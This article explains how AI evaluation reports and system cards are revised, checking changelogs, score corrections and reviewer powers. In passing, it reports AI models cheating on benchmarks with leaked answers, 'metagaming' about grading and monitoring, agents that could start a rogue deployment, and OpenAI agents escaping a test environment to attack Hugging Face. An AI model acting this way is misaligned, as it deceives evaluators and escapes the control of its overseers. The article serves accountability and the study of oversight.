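# Recording and publishing changes to AI evaluation reports

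## AI evaluation reports and who can change them

An AI evaluation report is a published account of tests of an AI model's capabilities or safety. The tests might measure how well a model can break into a computer system, or whether it will answer questions about dangerous pathogens. Model developers, government institutes and independent research groups write these reports, and revise them before publication and often afterward. The people who make or request revisions usually have an interest in the outcome, such as a product to launch, a secret to keep or a working relationship to preserve. Readers need to know who could change a report, and when, to judge how far to trust it.

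### Who writes them

A developer publishes its own evaluation report, called a system card or model card, with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, covers the model's handling of harmful requests, its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards), its skill at cyberattacks and its tendency to stay within the limits people set. OpenAI's staff wrote up the results and did some of the testing jointly with outside firms such as Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find their weak points.

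The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The longer name in that title is new, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the centre as "recently renamed" in late October 2026. A typical report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 21 pages on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI ran its own tests, printed the developer's claims beside its results, and concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as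 capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was set up in November 2023 and tests models before and after release. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It publishes many of its findings as short posts, such as one on September 28, 2026, about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

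METR is an independent research organisation that assesses risks from the most advanced models. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

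A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which tests it will run and how it will act on the results. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. In the system card, OpenAI applies that definition to Astra and reports that it is the company's first model to reach that level. A change to either document can alter whether Astra is rated "Critical". If OpenAI redefined the term, Astra might no longer qualify, even with the same test scores, and a complete record of edits to the system card would not show why.

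Developers sometimes put policy into their evaluation reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to a promise, made in the card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5. Anyone tracking Anthropic's commitments therefore has to track its system cards as well as its framework.

### From test run to revision

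The Opus 4.6 card is convenient to follow because it describes how Anthropic tested the model and decided to release it.

**Test runs.** Three Anthropic teams (Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel) tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training. For the final capabilities assessment, they compiled the scores from all the snapshots, which is the cautious choice. The report hasn't been written at this stage, but the people who pick the snapshots, prompts and settings determine what it can contain, and here they work for the company that sells the model. These choices also affect outside evaluations. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a custom prompt from Z.ai, the developer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

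The teams summarised their findings in an internal capabilities report, which a separate group, Alignment Stress Testing, then critiqued. Both documents went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, who decided which level of safeguards the model required. Several people could therefore shape the wording before any outsider saw it, and the two with the final say also had to consider the model's launch. They had wide room for judgement in this case. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds that Anthropic had set for easily ruling out a higher risk level in automated AI research, so the company ruled it out mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its own employees.

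METR (2026), an independent evaluator, explained in a post on confidentiality that only the researchers directly involved have information about non-public models, and that they discuss these models by codename. This protects the developer, but it also means that few people see an early draft and could later testify to what it contained.

During pre-publication review, a developer or an official sees the draft and may comment on it, ask for changes or block it. With a system card, the developer reviews its own work, including the passages on outside testing. Anthropic's card, for example, has sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, another evaluator, and readers of the card see their findings in a document that Anthropic edits.

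An outside evaluator has to negotiate with the companies it evaluates over who can change its report. Under earlier arrangements with some companies, METR had to submit certain reports for approval. It secured better terms for the *Frontier Risk Report*, under which the four companies received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date but had no right to approve the public text. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, and until a company had approved some of that information for release, it could withdraw from the exercise without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment.

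Political officials may review a government institute's reports, and they can also stop publication. The White House reportedly did this with CAISI's assessments in June 2026.

Whoever publishes the report chooses its release date and headline. When CAISI released its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the NIST announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His department both oversaw CAISI and promoted the American AI industry.

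A report's date can also be misleading by the time the report is released. The cover of the GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8, 2026. On the accompanying web page, CAISI (2026) said it completed the work on July 8 and released it on July 17. The report includes Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so somebody edited the text after July 8. The figure is harmless background, but a reader cannot tell from the document whether it was the only late addition.

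The publisher can replace the file at any time after release. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 system card on four dates in the month after launch and listed the changes at the front. Outsiders can press for a revision, but only the publisher can make it. The publisher has a reason to correct mistakes because it wants to protect its reputation for accuracy, but it may also want to correct them without drawing attention to them, because it is selling the product.

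### Correction, changed judgement, removal, non-publication

People often describe quite different acts as "editing a report", and each calls for a different kind of record.

Correcting an error means replacing a statement that was wrong when the authors made it. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, on September 22, 2026, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

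Changing a judgement means drawing a different conclusion from the evidence, or a more or less confident one. On September 9, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card's alignment section, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The entry mentions no new score, but the change affects how much the existing scores should reassure a reader.

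Correcting an error in a report need not change its conclusion, as a review by METR (2026) illustrates. In a Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted one missing survey response as a negative answer, and it thought the report's evidence was inadequate in any case. It still agreed with the conclusion, because further evidence had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic could therefore fix the count or rewrite the argument, and keep the same judgement either way. Readers could not tell which it had done from a note that read "survey results corrected".

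A redaction is the removal of text from a version meant for publication, and the publisher may or may not mark the gap. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions or the tone. Readers have to take that on trust, but they know roughly what is missing. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR flagged redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged removing some supporting detail without a specific note.

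Evaluation reports often go unpublished, which leaves no public text to compare with anything. UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by late 2025, and it said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. According to NIST, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased. There can be good reasons for withholding such work, but outsiders have little chance of assessing those reasons if they do not know that an evaluation took place.

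One edit can combine several of these acts. Another of OpenAI's September 9 changes concerned "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it. OpenAI described three changes in a single entry: a new emphasis in the text, additional examples, and the removal of a comparison plot "to reduce confusion". Someone keeping a record should list these separately, since the removed plot may matter to a reader who has no interest in the rest. The useful test is whether a change is material, meaning that it could alter what a reader concludes about a result, the conditions of a test, a risk judgement or a commitment. A material change that the publisher does not identify in its own account is a silent change, whatever the motive.

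### Who relies on the text

A UK government factsheet describes companies using UK AISI's work to make deployment decisions. Buyers are an audience too, and under an agreement announced by NIST, CAISI will support AI evaluation in federal procurement. Evaluators also use each other's reports. METR drew on system cards for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and CAISI quoted Z.ai's published claims to dispute one of them. Journalists use the cards as evidence about the evaluators. Transformer argued that UK AISI was outperforming CAISI, citing as part of its evidence recent OpenAI and Anthropic cards that listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. If either company later edited those lists, readers could no longer find the text on which the argument was based.

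Readers usually can't check a published AI evaluation result against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standardised tests). For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. So if a publisher changes a number, there is rarely another result that could reveal the change, and even where there is one, a discrepancy might have an innocent cause.

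A report's title may not identify a single version. OpenAI revised the "GPT-6 Astra System Card" on September 9, 22 and 29, so a citation to that title could refer to any of at least four versions. The last one includes appendices on two other models and on a line of always-on agents. OpenAI also warns that the card's scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at their launch. A regulator's citation of a score is therefore incomplete without the version's date.

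### Changelog, redline and edit history

Three kinds of record let a reader recover an earlier state of a report, to very different degrees.

A changelog is the publisher's own list of changes, usually selective and in prose, with as much detail as the publisher chooses to give. OpenAI's entry on HealthBench gives the reason for the correction but not the old scores, so a reader who did not save the earlier card cannot tell from the entry whether Astra's results went up or down. Anthropic's entries for Opus 4.6 often print the old and new figures together, which lets a reader recover the earlier figures.

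A redline is a marked-up copy showing every textual difference between two versions. Anyone who holds both copies can make one, so it does not depend on which changes the publisher chooses to disclose. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside monitor, compared copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card from September 2 and September 5, 2026. It found that OpenAI had dropped one reference and replaced one link, and it judged that the safety assessment was unaffected. ConductAtlas published a hash with each copy, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all, so that others can check whether they hold the same text. As the example shows, a redline includes minor edits and does not rank changes by importance. It also does not show who made a change or why, and it misses any wording that was added and then removed between the two copies.

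An edit history is the full sequence of versions, with what changed between them, when, by whom and why. Only a full history lets a reader reconstruct how a sentence reached its current form. METR provided part of one for its review of Anthropic's Risk Report. It published the original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, attached an appendix on the differences to both, and recommended that readers use the original. A reader can compare the two files to see what changed and look up the reasons in the appendix. A complete edit history would also include the drafts that preceded the original review and name the person behind each change.

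## Recording corrections to published results

The publisher of an evaluation report can keep every version of the file available and write changelog entries only for changes that might be material, meaning that they might alter what a reader should believe about the model. Fixing a capital letter in a footnote does not need an entry. If the publisher leaves out a material change by mistake, anybody can still find it by comparing two versions.

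### What to record

Every change to a published score, however small, needs an entry. Somebody may already have quoted the old score, and without an entry, a reader who checks the quotation against the revised report will think it is a mistake. Small changes can also add up. A publisher that never listed revisions of less than half a point could raise a score by two points in five steps without telling anyone.

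The larger the change, the more prominent the entry should be. The usual point of comparison is the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator had drawn a different set of questions of the same kind. For a model that answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A correction much smaller than the standard error seldom changes what a reader should conclude about the model's ability. Such a correction may still matter if it reverses the order of two models or moves a score across a threshold at which the developer has promised to act.

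A known mistake should be corrected even if its effect on the score is smaller than the standard error. Random variation is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but many mistakes push it in one direction. For example, a model that has looked up some of the answers will tend to score too high.

An entry should contain the eight items listed in the table below, which also shows an example that Anthropic added to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in March 2026. The example concerns BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks a model to find obscure facts by searching the web. Some of the answers have leaked online, so a model can copy them instead of doing the research, which Anthropic counts as cheating.

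| Item | Why a reader needs it | Anthropic's BrowseComp entry (single agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | The publisher usually replaces the old file | 83.97% |
| New value | To update anything that quotes the old one | 83.73% |
| Place | One score often appears in several charts and passages | Two charts, both identified |
| Date | To tell which version a citation refers to | March 6, 2026 |
| Cause | A typing error affects one number, but a faulty test may affect many | Better cheating detection flagged 3 more answers |
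| Re-run or not | A new run adds random variation and lets the publisher choose between results | No: Anthropic marked the 3 answers wrong |
| Effect on conclusions | To make the publisher check, and save the reader from guessing | Missing |
| Approver | To show whether that person also had a stake in the launch | Missing |

For the last item, a job title such as "head of evaluations" is enough, because the reader needs to know only the approver's role. None of the entries in the Anthropic changelogs discussed here identifies an approver.

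### Checking the BrowseComp correction

The entry contains enough detail for an outsider to check the arithmetic. According to Anthropic, BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score of 83.97% means 1,063 correct answers and 83.73% means 1,060. The difference matches the three answers that Anthropic disallowed. The correction of 0.24 percentage points is less than a quarter of the standard error at that score, which is about 1.03 points, so it is not a reason to think differently of the model's search skills.

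Anthropic also corrected the BrowseComp score for a multi-agent setup, in which one copy of the model delegates research to others. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, again a difference of three answers, but Anthropic used a different method to correct it. Its improved detection flagged 11 answers. Anthropic then blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model got 8 of the 11 right.

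Anthropic did not re-run the three questions with disallowed answers in the single-agent run. If re-running them had gone as well as it did for the eleven in the multi-agent run, the model would have recovered about two of them and scored 83.89%, so the published figure is, if anything, slightly low. Anthropic's comparison, which puts the multi-agent setup 2.8 points ahead, is between a partly re-run score and one that was only marked down. The effect is tiny here but could be large on a smaller benchmark, and readers can only spot it because Anthropic recorded which questions it ran again.

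Anthropic added that it had re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. That configuration is the top point on one of the two corrected charts, which plots the scores of Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at several limits on how much text the model may process. The chart's other scores may still include a few leaked answers, but Opus 4.6's lead of about 20 points over Opus 4.5 is far too large for those to explain.

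A similar entry from February 17 records that Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection found three more cases of cheating. Three answers in 2,500 are worth 0.12 points, which is consistent with the change. Both corrections lowered the model's scores, as one would expect from running a better detector on the same transcripts, and an even better detector might find more cheating.

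Other changelog entries are less informative than they look. On February 10, Anthropic changed a score on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6% without giving a cause or naming the model. The section shows that the score belongs to the older Opus 4.5, though most readers would assume it belongs to Opus 4.6, the subject of the card. Opus 4.6 scores 73.9% without tools and 77.3% with an image-cropping tool, so the correction widened the new model's lead by a tenth of a point. An entry needs to name the model and the configuration as well as the section.

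On February 6, the first date in the changelog, Anthropic replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout. OSWorld tests how well a model operates a computer, and OSWorld-Verified is a revised edition of it. The old label could have led readers to compare the score with another model's result on the original edition, which is a different test.

### A reworded commitment

The most important entry in the Opus 4.6 changelog concerns a promise rather than a score. Anthropic had promised sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might secretly undermine the people using it. In the first version of the card, Anthropic described the promise as covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". In the February 10 version, it changed this to "all future frontier models".

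Adding the word "frontier" narrows the promise. A small, cheap model released a year later might easily outperform Opus 4.5 while lagging well behind Anthropic's best model at the time. The first wording would require Anthropic to publish a report on that model. Under the second, Anthropic could say that it was not a frontier model, and Anthropic would decide what counted as "frontier".

Anthropic said it made the change to "accurately mirror" the language of the Opus 4.5 card, where it had made the promise. If the word "frontier" appears there, the Opus 4.6 card had misquoted the promise and the commitment never changed. The Opus 4.5 card is public and worth checking, because the redline would look the same if Anthropic had weakened the promise. Even if Anthropic's reason is right, people who read the Opus 4.6 card in its first days came away thinking the promise was broader than it was,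 and the entry should have told them so.

The entry gives the old wording, the new wording, the section, the date and the cause. But it is the last of three items for that day, after some new hyperlinks and the MMMU-Pro correction of a tenth of a point, so a reader skimming the list could easily mistake it for another minor change. Publishers should put material changes at the top of the list and the rest under a separate heading.

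Anthropic's file server holds both the first version and the February 10 version, and comparing them confirms the wording in the entry. The changelog does not link to either. The sentence was on page 12 of the first version but moved to page 13 when Anthropic inserted a page for the changelog, so section numbers are more reliable references than page numbers.

In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic recorded a change of wording much more fully, printing the old and new definitions side by side with their version numbers. The change was to the threshold in its safety framework for AI that helps people develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The old definition covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers AI that can replace the scarce experts a weapons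 project would otherwise have to recruit, where the harm could be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic also recorded its view of the effect, calling the change a clarification and arguing that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold would place them below the new one too. The new wording may have mattered more for the next model. Twelve days later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, while also stating that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That conclusion might have been harder to defend under the old definition, although the old definition also required greater damage. A publisher that changes a definition should therefore work out how the change affects models it is about to assess, as well as those it has already assessed.

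### Changes that leave the scores alone

Correcting the description of a test can matter as much as correcting its result, because readers interpret a score in light of how the developer ran the test. On June 3, 2026, six days after releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in a section on multi-agent tests. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word.) No score changed, but a token limit can affect performance. In Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens made a substantial difference on the hardest BrowseComp questions. Readers who trusted the original description would have greatly underestimated how much computation the model was free to use. The entry recording this correction gives the old and new wording but doesn't identify the results they apply to.

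The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a similar correction with a better explanation. In a June 2026 changelog entry, Anthropic reported that it had "mistakenly described a grading change" to a benchmark called BenchCAD, when the published runs did not yet include that change. The scores were therefore what Anthropic had measured, and only the description was wrong. The entry places the correction in Section 8.15.4, but the card's table of contents lists BenchCAD under 8.16.4 and the methodology of the multi-agent tests under 8.15.4, so the entry's section number may be wrong.

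Reports can also contain attribution errors that don't affect any numbers. On April 8, 2026, a day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had credited to the new model, because the words had come from Opus 4.6. Anthropic was right to remove the quotation, but the changelog entry does not reproduce it, so anyone who had already used it in an article or a talk could not recognise it from the entry. An entry about a deletion should include enough of the deleted text to identify it, unless there is a security reason to leave it out.

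On the same day, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, "to reflect the most recent version of their report". The entry does not describe the findings or how they had changed. A developer has an interest in how readers understand outside criticism, so when it revises a summary of someone else's work, it should give the date of the version it is summarising and state whether the other party has approved the new summary.

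On June 25, 16 days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed the executive summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that the model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. The new wording made the model sound safer. Anthropic explained that it was bringing the summary into line with a later section.

A copy of the card that a third party saved between June 11 and June 25 supports that explanation. In that copy, Anthropic (2026) called the risk "low" in the summary but had already concluded in the main text that the risk "remains very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The correction therefore fixed an error in the summary and did not reflect a change in judgement. The corrected summary still omits the comparison with earlier models. Both the error and the omission were material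 for the many people who read only the summary.

Developers sometimes rewrite a description because the product has changed. The first version of the Fable 5 card described a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic wrote of "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the passage on June 10 in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), whose title objects that users would not know when the safeguard affected them. The next day, Anthropic announced in the changelog that it had changed both the safeguard and the description. The card now describes a system that passes such requests to an older Claude Opus model. Anthropic's apps notify users which model answered.

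The original description was accurate when Anthropic wrote it, so changing it was not a correction, and the record should preserve the old description and the dates when it applied. People used Fable 5 under the first safeguard for a short time, and anyone who studies their results will need to know how that safeguard worked. Anthropic kept some of this information in the card's section on model welfare, but deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, calling it "no longer relevant". The footnote is still relevant to a researcher studying the launch, though not to somebody choosing a model today. The changelog does not quote the old description, and Willison's post is now one of the places to find it.

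### Late corrections and replaced charts

A changelog entry normally gives the date the publisher changed the file. Readers also need the date the publisher learned of the mistake. For example, Anthropic released the card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with wrong figures for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks", which gives the model programming tasks that have no legitimate solution. It published the right figures on August 5, in an addendum for the next model, Opus 4.1, but did not correct the original card until September 2.

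For those 28 days Anthropic had two official documents with different figures for the same test, and the older one had no warning in its changelog. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the delay in the entry, but the entry refers the reader to a footnote and gives neither the old nor the new figures. The changelog's July entry is worse, since its only substantive item is "Added footnote 28". A publisher that needs time to revise a long document can put a one-line warning at the front on the day it finds the error.

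Charts are harder to correct openly than numbers, because they have no single old value to print. Schmalbach's *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* describes a chart in Anthropic's launch post for Claude Sonnet 5 that plotted BrowseComp performance against cost. In the original, Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 4.8, and the cost axis ended at about $10. Anthropic replaced it with a chart whose cost axis runs to $50 and in which Sonnet 5 looks much better.

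According to Schmalbach, Anthropic acknowledged the replacement in a note on the launch post, explaining that the first chart had used a simpler method that underestimated Sonnet 5. The new chart used Anthropic's standard method for such tests, with a budget of 10 million tokens and tools for managing long searches. Schmalbach accepts that the new chart may be more accurate, but he objects that people who want to compare the two have to rely on screenshots. He thinks Anthropic should have published both charts with their data, the exact difference in method and a dated note.

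Anthropic's explanation is plausible, given how much the token limit had affected Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. The old chart is still useful, though, because the two charts show how the model performs under different conditions, and a customer with a simple setup and a small budget might learn more from the old one. Schmalbach's remedy would also have taken Anthropic very little work, since it already had the image and the data.

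### The GPT-6 Astra announcement

OpenAI changed scores in its September 3, 2026, announcement of GPT-6 Astra without providing entries that readers could consult about the changes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived snapshots of the page for Fortune. OpenAI first published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and later republished it with different figures. Some of these figures had changed again by the following evening, when Fortune published the story.

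| Score | Sept. 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept. 3, about 5:20 p.m. | Sept. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's model. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was still 4.2% in the 3:11 p.m. snapshot. Forlini dates the later FrontierMath figures to 5:17 p.m. and the hallucination figures to 5:20 p.m. The Next Web (2026) also recorded Sol's FrontierMath score as 83.0% on September 4.

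The afternoon's changes to FrontierMath made Astra look better by comparison, because its score stayed the same while both rivals' scores fell. Other changes had the opposite effect. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. On OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%.

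An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint (a saved state of the model), the scaffold (the software around the model) and the run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had corrected the figures to show its "best estimate" of how the models on offer perform, and to let users compare them meaningfully. The company was considering whether to restore Sol's ExploitBench score to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

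OpenAI also said that changes between a draft and the final version are normal because it always verifies results before publication. Journalists had received a draft with a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and the live page later showed 99.99%. OpenAI first blamed the page's withdrawal on a bug in its publishing software, then on an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

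Some of this is convincing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because developers are still choosing the checkpoint and settings. OpenAI also reversed several of the flattering changes within about a day, which does not fit well with a plan to mislead.

But random variation does not account for all of the figures. FrontierMath Tier 4 is small, with 43 problems in the June 2026 version listed by Epoch AI, which maintains it. One problem is worth 2.3 points, and the standard error of a score near 83% is almost 6 points, so a difference of ten points between two runs would not be very surprising. However, Forlini reports that OpenAI usually takes its competitors' scores from published leaderboards and does not test those models itself. If it did so here, there was no new run to introduce random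 variation, so OpenAI must have switched to a different source, setting or version of the test, and readers cannot tell which.

Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, a change that is within "a few percentage points" but halves the rate. Sol's rate fell at the same time, so OpenAI may have changed the test or its grading rather than just rerunning it. Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. Readers would normally compare such a change with the standard error, but calculating it requires the number of questions. Anka Reuel, the lead author of *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy told Forlini that the Astra system card does not give that number.

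Reuel and Hardy also described "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test under different conditions until it gets a score it likes. They did not show that OpenAI had done this. If OpenAI had recorded each change, its cause, and whether it had rerun the test, readers could have judged for themselves. Chen wants something like this to become an industry norm. OpenAI already lists dated revisions for the Astra system card and could use the same procedure for its announcements.

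Translations make the record harder to keep. The Japanese version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, while the Filipino version gives 99%. A translator may have shortened the number or worked from an earlier text. Whoever corrects a score has to correct every copy the publisher controls, and the entry should list those copies.

### When an evaluator re-scores its results

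Independent evaluators have less reason than a developer to favour one model, but a mistake in their methods can affect every model they have tested. METR's time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes the correction. A full 20% cut would lower a time horizon of 320 minutes to 256.

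A correction like this also affects figures that METR or others have calculated from the old values. The best known is the doubling time since 2024, which METR calculated as 89 days from the January table. The correction lowered the values for recent models, so growth looks a little slower. Lowering every model's value by the same proportion would have left the doubling time unchanged. As a rough guide, two years of growth at the old rate is 8.2 doublings, and taking 20% off the final value removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. Growth is still rapid, but a forecast that relied on a particular model's horizon might no longer hold. An evaluator that re-scores its results should list the derived figures it has checked and say which it has replaced.

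The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, changed a much smaller number, but the effect was more visible. In the March 2026 version of its paper on the benchmark, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision, it was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores differ by only 0.13 percentage points, and both mean that the models could do almost nothing on the test, but the revision moved first place from Google to Anthropic. It also changed the baseline for measuring progress, so Astra's later score of 62.7% is about 170 times the March figure but about 125 times the April one.

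That 62.7% also depends on the harness, the set of tools through which a model takes the test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, close to the figure that OpenAI advertised. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize will publish both results side by side from now on, which should stop people from mistaking a change of harness for a change in the model. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet gave the standard result as 66% in a post, but the foundation's table lists 62.7%. The Next Web treated the foundation's blog as the primary record. An evaluator can spare its readers from having to choose between conflicting figures by stating in advance which page holds its official scores, and by correcting that page first.

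## Recording changes made before publication

Before publication, only the evaluator and its reviewers hold copies of a report, so the public cannot learn of a change unless one of them discloses it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 produced in partnership with developers and three, all on Chinese models, produced without company involvement. One of the 12 covers GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR (2025) sent OpenAI a preliminary version on November 14, 2025, and published the report on November 19, but people outside the two organisations cannot see what changed in between.

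### Four powers over a draft

An evaluator usually shows its draft to the developer because it signed a nondisclosure agreement to get access to the model, and the developer wants to check that the draft reveals no secrets. If the evaluator is a government institute, the department that runs it may also review the draft. A senior official there can ask for changes without a contract because the authors work for the same department.

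A reviewer may have any of four powers: checking facts, asking for redactions, adding a reply, and approving or blocking release.

A reviewer who checks facts points out mistakes, and the evaluator decides what to do about them. The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could point out mistakes in their courtesy draft, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Factual warnings can also change the results. Two days before sharing its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR learned that a bug might have affected the model it was testing. It collected new results and listed the warning and its date in an appendix.

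Requests for redaction usually concern secret information, and an evaluator bound by a nondisclosure agreement often cannot refuse them. Their effect therefore depends on how much of the report relies on such information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint effort with Redwood Research, draws on more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms, which came close to letting it block the report.

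A reviewer with a right of reply publishes its own view beside the evaluator's text instead of changing it, much as an audited body may respond to its auditors. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood, so readers could compare the two. OpenAI had commented on METR's draft, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

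The strongest power a company can have over a report is to approve or block its release. METR (2026) told readers of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Anthropic could veto METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A veto can affect the text even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator has a reason to agree when the company asks for a milder adjective. This is true even if the contract describes the review as a check for secrets.

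### What METR discloses

METR has published its terms with several developers, which makes it possible to compare them.

| METR report | What the company could do | What METR discloses about changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Approve the text or block parts of it | None to conclusions, takeaways or tone, and no others that METR considered problematic |
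| *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently | Minor edits for accuracy or to add information; some unmarked redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's R&D section (May 2026) | Redact or veto | No redactions; the main differences between two versions |
| Hugging Face incident (August 2026) | Redact non-public information | Redactions, usually described in the text; corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

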